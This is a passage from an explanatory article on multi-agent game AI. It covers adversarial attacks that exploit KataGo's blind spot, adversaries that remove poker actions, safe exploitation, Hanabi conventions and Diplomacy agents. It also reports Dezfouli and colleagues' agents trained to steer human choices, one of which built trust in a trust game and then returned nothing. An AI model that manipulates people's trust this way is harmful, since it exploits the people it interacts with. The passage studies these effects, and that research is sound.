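| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
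| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against the nine-round program used less than 5% of that program's computing power. But it almost stopped winning once the program used 4,096 visits per move, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat ordinary KataGo at such settings. Extra search also helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against that network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

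Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. A program might therefore become secure if it trained against enough different attacks, but nobody knows how many that would be.

### Why suspicion falls on self-play

The transformer was beaten too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. But every program known to have the weakness appears to have trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program explores too little when its opponent has identical strength and reasoning. Both copies may learn the same faulty way of judging whether a group is safe. If neither has learned to attack a ring, neither loses a game by misjudging one, so training doesn't correct the error.

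This is an argument by elimination, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would compare self-play with another method that produces an equally strong Go program. They suggest either training an agent against a growing population of different strategies or using the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. Until someone tries this in Go, self-play remains the main suspected cause, but this hasn't been proven.

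The mistake is hard to remove partly because it comes from a rule that usually works. In the March 2026 Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a group of stones normally survives if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. The count can give the wrong answer for a group that forms a loop, because two apparently false eyes can keep it alive. This sometimes confuses people too, but they usually understand it after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of many separate variations.

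By the time of the interview, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the positions it had previously gotten wrong, because Wu had added so many of them to its training. But Wu said that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". Rings can vary in size and can be involved in fights between three or four groups at once, so the added examples never cover every combination.

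KataGo has since also adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often. These improvements are in ordinary games, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker, so the new architecture alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

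Researchers have used similar methods to find weaknesses in programs that play other games, for example by training an exploiter against DORA, which learned Diplomacy from scratch. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that, instead of training an attacker, searches for starting positions in simulated football where an existing program, TiZero, does much worse than other policies would. The search repeatedly alters the positions and keeps the ones with the largest shortfall. One of the failures it found involved the offside rule.

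### Poker agents that lose some of their actions

After training, an agent may face a change in its opponent's strategy, or it may lose an option it used to have, for instance when a part fails or a regulator bans a strategy. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied the loss of actions in self-play agents, mostly in versions of Leduc poker. A second learning program, the adversary, learned which legal actions to remove from one player, and in which situations, to make that player's results as bad as possible. It always left the player at least one action.

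In the largest version, with 5,531 situations for the player, the agent lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions available. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00, or 4.8 times as much, when the adversary chose which to remove. In ordinary Leduc poker, with about 50 situations, the ratio was 2.2. Kujur also ran a comparison in which random removal affected exactly as many situations as the adversary did. The agent lost 1.03 per hand under random removal and 2.32 under the adversary's choices, so the adversary's choice of situations matters a lot.

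The player did not recover even after extended training following the removals. Kujur found that the damage was greater in self-play, where the opponent also keeps learning and can exploit the player's forced moves.

These results are weaker evidence of a learned blind spot than the cyclic attack, in which KataGo could have saved its ring but failed to play the necessary moves. A poker player who cannot fold or raise at important moments would lose money even with perfect play, and the lack of recovery suggests that lost options explain much of the damage. Separating the effect of lost options from that of a blind spot would require comparing each agent with the best possible strategy in the reduced game.

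### The price of exploiting an opponent

Wang and colleagues' attacker beats KataGo because it has an accurate model of one opponent, and it loses to amateurs because its strategy works against almost nobody else. Any agent that tries to exploit a particular opponent runs some risk of losing to others. An equilibrium strategy avoids this risk but gives up possible winnings. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), a study of opponent modelling in poker, calls this approach "a pessimistic viewpoint" because it is designed for an opponent who plays perfectly.

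Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 point per round. An agent that plays each sign a third of the time averages zero against any opponent.

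The agent could compromise by playing paper in a fraction m of the rounds and playing uniformly in the rest. It would then earn 0.25m from the original opponent and lose m to one who had switched to scissors. With m at 0.2, for example, it gains 0.05 or loses 0.2. If the chance that the opponent has switched is q, the expected result is

m · [0.25(1 − q) − q],

which is positive only when q is below 0.2. The value of m makes no difference to that threshold. Mixing in uniform play makes the bet smaller, but the odds stay the same.

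A better compromise is to play paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and scissors never. This earns about 0.17 from the original opponent, two thirds of the possible gain, and can lose at most 0.33, one third of the possible loss. Simple mixing with the same maximum loss would earn only about 0.08. The compromise earns more because it drops scissors, which does badly against so much rock, but keeps enough rock to limit the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

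People notice and exploit predictable opponents. In Sundvall and Dyson's (2022) *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, participants played rock-paper-scissors against computers. When the computer followed an exploitable pattern, participants learned to beat it, even if this meant abandoning a choice that had just won. Against a computer they could not exploit, they played almost randomly. People therefore can't be relied on to keep choosing rock against an agent that always plays paper.

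### Safe exploitation in poker

Poker researchers have developed methods for finding good compromises in games too complex to work out by hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's errors while guaranteeing the value of the game on average. By that strict standard, no departure from uniform play is safe in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, so many methods let the agent risk a limited amount.

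*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes one common method, the restricted Nash response. The agent prepares for an opponent who follows a predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the agent plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. If p is lower, it plays all three moves equally often, and if p is higher, it always plays paper.

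Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found an even better trade-off in Leduc poker. Against one opponent who made small errors in many situations, a response with p at 0.5 kept 46% of the gain from full exploitation but was only 6% as exploitable. The best p varied considerably between opponents, so Li and Huang's agent adjusts it during play.

Li and Huang's agent counts how often the opponent takes each action and compares the frequencies with equilibrium play. It acts on a difference only when the evidence is statistically strong, and then it assumes the smallest difference consistent with that evidence. Before using a new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a limit set by the user. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may miss some winnings, but its maximum average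 loss stays within the limit. Li and Huang also tested an agent that used the same model but mixed full exploitation with equilibrium play. That agent's exploitability was 2.04, compared with 0.15 for their own.

This check requires a calculation over the whole game, which is possible in Leduc poker but not in Go or full-scale poker. Jeary and Turrini address a related problem in large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, where developers have only an approximate equilibrium, so the agent cannot guarantee the true value of the game. They propose using the worst result that the agent's own approximate strategy could produce as the guarantee instead, which is practical but weaker.

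Agents can also learn to exploit opponents from experience. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the history of previous hands to take advantage of weak play, while also holding up against equilibrium opponents in two small poker games. The second result doesn't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because an exploitable strategy can also break even against an equilibrium opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who always plays scissors. A convincing test needs an opponent trained to attack the agent.

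An accurate model of an opponent can become dangerous if the opponent changes. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) gives an agent a limited budget for departing from a safe strategy over a whole session. Before each departure, the agent considers how much it could lose now and whether to save the budget for a better opportunity. Otherwise, small risks that seem reasonable in single hands can add up, especially if the agent relies on an outdated model of its opponent.

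### Agents that learn human weaknesses

KataGo's blind spot makes it lose games, but normally does no other harm. Someone who studies a ring position with the program could get bad advice, but the error does not systematically favour any group of people or one side of a contested judgement, so it is not a value-laden bias as defined here. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could be far more serious, because they would harm other people.

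Deliberate exploitation raises the question of values more directly. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player who favours rock loses nothing to a uniform agent and 0.25 per round to one that always plays paper. Competent developers build poker agents that seek out opponents' errors and poker agents that don't. When people play for real money, this choice affects how much the weaker players lose, so a tendency to seek out human errors can be a value-laden bias even though the agent's only objective is to win.

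In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents to exploit such errors in three experiments. They first trained a network to imitate the choices of people doing an ordinary version of a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human participants. The method resembles victim-play, with a model of human behaviour as the frozen victim.

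In the first experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards. The simulations suggest that the adversary assigned rewards to the target square when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one.

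The second experiment tested attention. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. They made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order of the symbols and 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about how each person was doing.

The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and sent some of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. For example, if the participant sent 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning 10 left both with 20. Participants were paid a cent for every unit they earned, so the adversary's choices affected small amounts of real money.

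Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for this game. The first, rewarded for maximising its own earnings, made generous repayments at first to gain people's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The second, rewarded for minimising the difference between the two players' total earnings, also used early repayments to encourage trust, but later returned enough to keep the totals close. It left a smaller gap than the first adversary or one that made random repayments.

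Both adversaries learned to influence people, and the designers' choice of reward determined who benefited. The adversary rewarded only for its own earnings broke trust in the last round because returning anything would have earned it nothing more. The designers made a value judgement when they chose to reward those earnings and ignore the participant's, whereas KataGo's blind spot may have been an accident of training. CSIRO's *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a statement from the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, makes a similar point about using such methods responsibly, and adds that the research could help people detect manipulation.

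These were short online tasks in which the adversary controlled the rewards, the symbols or the repayments, so they don't show how well the method would work in everyday life. The method also depends on data about the people it targets. In simulations of the first task, an adversary trained on human data steered the model of human behaviour to the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm. The human data came from people doing the task without anyone trying to manipulate them. A company that records how its customers play or shop may already have similar data.

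## Hanabi: private conventions and human partners

KataGo's training against copies of itself left it vulnerable to unusual opponents. In a cooperative game, the same kind of training can leave an agent unable to work with unfamiliar partners. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Hanabi, a card game in which all players are on the same team.

In Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team can recover a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The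 team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no stack. It scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, and usually scores zero if it loses all three lives.

Tokens are scarce, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that a card is green. If the partners have agreed to name a card's colour only when it can be played, the player also knows that the card is safe to play. This agreement is a convention, and the partners could have used numbers instead.

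### Signals that only copies understand

Self-play can produce conventions without any agreement. Suppose an untrained agent happens to play its oldest card slightly more often after a red hint. Its copy then scores a little better by giving red hints when the oldest card is playable, which makes playing the oldest card after a red hint more rewarding. As in the button game, a small accident can grow into a fixed rule, but in Hanabi this can happen to many more signals.

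In the study that introduced other-play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to get its partner to discard its first card, but the partner responded to that hint by playing its second card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, had already reported scores barely above zero when agents from separate runs of two other methods played together.

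### Shuffling the colours

Other-play solved the lever game by relabelling the equal levers at random, and it treats Hanabi's colours the same way. Swapping all the red cards with all the blue ones changes nothing important about the game. The numbers are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2.

Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling of the colours for each player. The players see cards and give hints under their own labels, and the program translates between them. Training otherwise proceeds as in self-play. If J is the expected score of a pair of policies, self-play maximises J(π, π), whereas other-play maximises

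E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled and the average runs over all 120 relabellings. A rule such as "red means play your oldest card" now fails, because one player's red is usually another colour to the partner. Rules based on numbers still work.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable. The table gives average scores.

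| Training method | With own copies | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents from all four methods score about 24 points with their own copies, so no one could tell from self-play scores alone which agents would make good partners. The prediction task helped even though it is unrelated to relabelling, probably because it encourages agents to rely on facts about the cards.

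Agents trained with other-play can still learn arbitrary rules. One learned to play its fifth card after any colour hint, and relabelling the colours doesn't change this rule because it treats all colours alike.

The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. In this test, teams kept their points when they ran out of lives. The team with the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

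Unlike some self-play agents, the one in this test played well with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, averaging 20.99 points. Separate training runs can therefore settle on similar conventions that people still find hard to follow, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

### Starting from literal meanings

Other-play works only if someone specifies which parts of the game are interchangeable. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves.

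The method uses a second network, the belief model, to estimate which cards the agent might be holding. This estimate assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all the earlier moves. The training program draws a possible hand from the estimate and simulates the agent's next move and the partner's reply as if that hand were real. The agent then learns from the simulated result. Both players in the simulation use π₁, the policy that is being trained. In symbols, an action's value and probability are

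Q(a) = E[ r + V(π₁) ], π₁(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/T).

Here r is the immediate reward, V(π₁) is the expected score from then on if everyone follows π₁, and the average is over the hands that are plausible under π₀. A lower temperature T puts more probability on the best action.

At level 1, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player's choice of hint conveys nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so when the partner calls a card green, the agent learns only that the card is green. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. At level 2, the level 1 policy replaces π₀, so the agent assumes that its partner tends to share helpful facts, and the agent can draw conclusions from what the partner chooses to mention. Each further level builds on the one below.

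A small game illustrates the difference from self-play. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game, which earns 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code, but half of them learn the opposite code from the rest, so pairs from separate runs win 10 or lose 10 about equally often. If Alice used the light, a level 1 Bob would learn nothing from it and decline to guess, earning the pair half a point. Alice shows him the animal instead, because that earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, which is also more than the 1 point for ending the game. The level 1 agents earned 5 points both with their own copies and with level 1 agents from separate runs.

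Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given starting policy π₀ and temperature T, so separate runs should agree. The proof requires players to take turns. In the button game, where both players press at once, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can end on either side.

In Hanabi, the researchers also paired their agents with a network that imitates people's moves on an online board game site.

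| Agent | With own copies | With agents from separate runs | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 averages nearly 21 points without conventions, and conventions add about three more, so partners can earn most of the score without agreeing on anything beforehand.

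The conventions that return at the higher levels still depend on the training method. Agents trained with other-play consistently learned to use number hints as signals to play a card. Level 4 averaged 21.78 points with an agent trained to signal by colour, but only 14.46 with one that signals by number. Other-play agents averaged 4.05 with the colour-signalling agent and 22.81 with the number-signalling one, although the latter was also trained with other-play. Both methods are reasonable, and their agents score about 24 with their own copies, so the rules of the game don't determine whether agents signal by colour or number.

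### The convention gap

A low cross-play score shows that agents rely on different conventions, but not how much they rely on them or when. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. For each card that someone plays, they calculate the probability p that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then record the outcome y as 1 if the card failed and 0 if it did not. Over N plays, the convention gap is

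(1/N) Σ p − (1/N) Σ y,

which is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

In their worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 elsewhere. The deck contains two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5, so the card must be one of eight unseen cards: a red 2, 3, 4 or 5, a blue 2, either of two blue 4s, or a blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s can be played successfully, so the card has a 5/8 chance of failing. If such plays failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

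Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what was said and seen, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint playable cards can also produce a lasting gap.

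| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
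| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The small gap at level 1 is what one would expect from an agent that takes hints literally. Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, but their plays fail less often than those of level 1 agents.

The figure for people with AI partners combines results from three very different rule-based agents. Outer gives informative hints without accounting for how its partner will act on them. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action, and Full also treats the hints it receives as signals. The cards that people played looked about equally risky with all three agents, but 34.4% failed with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. The gap was also larger with Intentional and Full among participants who had played with both kinds of partner. An agent's design therefore affects how competent its human partner appears. Two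 of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, but the overall gap was still +14.6 points when every participant was weighted equally.

### Why the gap is not skill

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) shows that a larger gap does not necessarily mean better play. Level 5 averages 24.16 points with its own copies, while the human games average 18.52, yet the human gap is larger. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of exactly zero and never loses a life.

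Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much level 5 depends on its main convention, which is to play a card soon after the partner names its colour. When they blocked it from playing such cards immediately, its average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and it made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they blocked it from playing any card that had received only colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points. The agent's score therefore depends on the convention, which it can partly preserve by waiting.

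In common situations, people and the higher levels behave similarly. They differ most in hints about one card that are meant to get the partner to play another. Players call the best-known version a finesse. Suppose a player learns that a card is a 2 when no 1 has been played. The 2 isn't playable yet, so someone who knows the convention may conclude that the card in an agreed position is the missing 1.

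In the 425 human games, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to a different card 193 times. If the hints are taken literally, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. None of the five levels learned to use indirect hints this way. Plays that followed a colour hint to another card made up 2.64% of human plays, with a gap of +61.3 points, but only 0.28% of level 5's plays, with a gap of +13.7 points.

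Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to produce such a hint. Every level interprets a hint as if a lower-level policy had chosen it, and level 1 uses hints only to share facts about the cards they touch. If so, the design decision that prevents arbitrary codes also prevents a useful human convention, and adding more levels might not help.

### The partners people prefer

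Scores also don't measure what it is like to play with an agent. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Siu and colleagues found that people preferred rule-based partners to partners trained by reinforcement learning, although both achieved similar scores. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) likewise notes that people regard rule-based agents as better teammates, even though learned agents had slightly outperformed them.

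This preference may have more to do with familiar conventions than with rules. Programmers who write a rule-based Hanabi agent usually give it conventions that people use, whereas nothing in self-play steers an agent toward them. The categories of rule-based and learned agents can also overlap, because a learned agent may pick up the habits of a rule-based partner it trains with. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with a learned agent trained by playing with the rule-based one.

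Siu and colleagues' result is a clear case of an objective that does not determine something people care about. A developer who compared the two agents by score would have no reason to choose the one that people would rather play with.

### Giving an agent the conventions in writing

People who want to play Hanabi together can read the same guide to its conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a guide helps a language model, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with bots that stand in for people. They trained the bots in self-play with an anchor policy imitated from recorded games. A description of the conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's average score in two-player games from 5.43 to 9.91, far below the 21.04 that off-belief level 4 achieved without any human data.

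Newer models do much better when they write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move themselves. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two hours to write a Hanabi program, test it against itself and revise it. Some models also received Level 1 of the H-group conventions, a system written down by players on the website hanab.live. The researchers then paired the programs with Dizdarević and colleagues' bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group rules.

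| Agent | With own copies | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots that imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief level 4 | 24.12 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Hybrid based on Fable's program | 24.31 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

With the guide, Fable's programs came close to the 21.05 points that the Will-Hanabi bot averages when playing with a copy of itself, and they also used the finesse. The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play, with an extra penalty when its choices differ from the program's. It combines the written conventions with skill gained from long training, and it scored higher than off-belief level 4 with both kinds of partner.

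Fable did fairly well with the Will-Hanabi bot even without the guide, perhaps because it already knew some of the conventions. The four models that Chirra and colleagues tested scored between 83% and 89% when asked to recall the Level 1 rules. Conventions published online can thus influence an agent even if its developers never mention them.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports much worse results, mostly with older models. In the game with the cat and the dog, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its choice as the usual or natural one. In a reduced version of Hanabi, a common failure involved the Good Touch Principle, a convention that every hinted card will eventually be played. The model receiving the hint assumed that the principle applied, but the model giving the hint had not followed it.

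The two studies differ partly because Chirra and colleagues let the models test and revise their programs. Newer models do not always do better. In the animal game, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option of showing the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently, but in other games it kept them from forming a useful convention during play.

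### Whose conventions count as human?

Most of the human evidence in these studies comes from players on hanab.live, including the human pairs in the convention gap studies and the people in the 147,621 games used to build Dizdarević and colleagues' bots. Those 147,621 games all follow the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this doesn't limit the bots much, because the H-group system is a collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways. That fairly describes the variety among players who use the system, but it offers little information about people who have never learned it.

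Fukushima and Puphal found evidence that hanab.live players bring their conventions with them instead of working them out together. In the data, pairs who played together only once, and whose members had played at most two games, still had a gap of +22.1 points. The human pattern of gaps reappeared almost exactly in a second set of games, but those games came from the same website, so they only confirm how this community plays.

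The choice of games introduces further bias. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. Fukushima and colleagues excluded 420 unfinished games, and the games Dizdarević and colleagues released publicly include none scoring below 13. Beginners' failures are therefore probably rarer in the data than in ordinary play.

Bots trained to imitate recorded players can also miss some of what those players do. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to imitate 1,700 of the released games. It reproduced the common response to colour hints, but on plays that followed a colour hint to another card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their bots on far more games, and those bots may have kept more of these conventions. The team checked them against recorded games and left tests with human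 partners to future work.

Results can differ with other stand-ins for people. Hu and colleagues thank the website Board Game Arena for the games used to train their imitator, and the people who tested other-play came from a board game club. Scores can differ sharply even between two stand-ins connected to hanab.live. Off-belief level 4 averages 19.70 points with the bots that imitate hanab.live players and 5.19 with the bot that follows the first level of those players' written rules. A developer could call the same agent a good or a poor partner for people, depending on which of these two tests they used.

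This choice could matter most to casual players who mean their hints literally. In Fukushima and Puphal's tests, level 1 averaged 21.09 points with a copy of itself but 19.33 with level 5. Level 5 treats a colour hint as a signal to play. When it played a card straight after a colour hint, the play failed 13.3% of the time with level 1 as its partner, compared with about 1% with a copy of itself. A beginner might have the same trouble with an agent trained to suit H-group players.

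By the definition used here, a self-play agent's private conventions are only a style while it plays with copies of itself. They become a value-laden bias once people have to play with the agent, because another design would have served those people better. Training on hanab.live games removes much of that disadvantage for people who know the H-group system but may leave it in place for everyone else. A developer who tested only with the standard bots wouldn't notice this difference, although tests with beginners and players from other communities would reveal it. The stakes in a card game are small. If an agent takes its conventions from a written guide, developers could give it a different guide for each group.

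## Diplomacy: playing from scratch and playing from human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but none can get far without help from a rival. An agent therefore has to coordinate with other players, as in Hanabi, while competing against them, as in chess. Researchers have trained some Diplomacy agents without human games, started others from human play, and kept others close to human play throughout. The three kinds of agent developed very different habits.

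### A game of temporary alliances

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre, and wins outright by controlling 18 centres. On each turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including a rival's, and fleets can carry armies across water. When two sides contest a region, the one with more support gets it, and if support is equal, usually nobody moves. A player who attacks alone therefore tends to make little progress.

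Support for a move works only if the two orders match. If France supports a German army into Belgium but the army goes to Holland, France has wasted its order. Players normally negotiate in private before each turn. In a version called no-press Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders, for example by offering a neighbour support it does not need as a sign of goodwill.

Most games end without an outright winner, so researchers need a rule for dividing the points. The usual one gives player i a share of

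Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²,

where C is a player's number of centres and the sum runs over all players. If three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score 61%, 24% and 15%. Another common rule splits the points equally among the survivors, so each of the three would get 33%. Under the first rule, taking a centre from a weak ally always raises a player's score. Under the second, it gains nothing unless it helps to eliminate someone or win outright. The choice of scoring rule therefore already affects how an agent should treat its allies.

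### DORA: strong alone, weak in company

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or extra reward terms. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA cannot evaluate them all. One network proposes promising combinations for each player, and another estimates the final scores likely to follow from different outcomes of the turn. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, chooses its orders from that equilibrium and trains both networks on the result.

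If DORA considered only the combinations of orders that its first network proposed, it could never learn a good one that the network missed. It therefore also randomly changes the orders of units that are close together in good combinations, and adds the best variation if it improves the result enough. In one game, an earlier version playing France rated its position highly but had overlooked the only two of Austria's more than four million legal combinations that would drive out an advanced French army. Human players quickly noticed both, and the final version also finds them.

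Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a popular two-player zero-sum variant with only France and Austria. They invited five of the variant's best players on the website webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, and let them practise against DORA as often as they liked. DORA outplayed them, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck, but like KataGo it was still highly exploitable. An exploiter that started from DORA's own networks and trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

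With seven players, an agent's results depended heavily on who else was playing. The researchers used SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, to represent human-like play. They also trained an agent that started with networks fitted to human games and then learned by self-play. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so it would score 14.3% if it were as good as its opponents.

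| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

Strength alone doesn't seem to explain SearchBot's 1.1%. If DORA were simply much stronger, a single DORA should score well above 14.3% among six SearchBots, and it doesn't. The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence that something else is involved. They used the same method with different seeds, and each did badly among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria. Two powers that attack a third have to agree on which unit moves and which supports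 it, so an agent that expects a different arrangement from everyone else keeps wasting its orders.

The lever game had the same problem, but there both players lost when they failed to match. In Diplomacy, the players who share a convention split what the outsider loses, even if the convention is arbitrary. When one SearchBot plays six DORAs, it scores 1.1% and they average 16.5% each.

Diplomacy therefore does not seem to break down into separate two-player contests, as MacQueen and Wright argue that poker with several players does.

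### Why a human start wears off

Starting from human play clearly helped, but the advantage shrank as training continued. The human-started agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. In its training games, a frozen model of human play proposed the actions it considered, which gave some protection against drifting away from human play. A version without that protection scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

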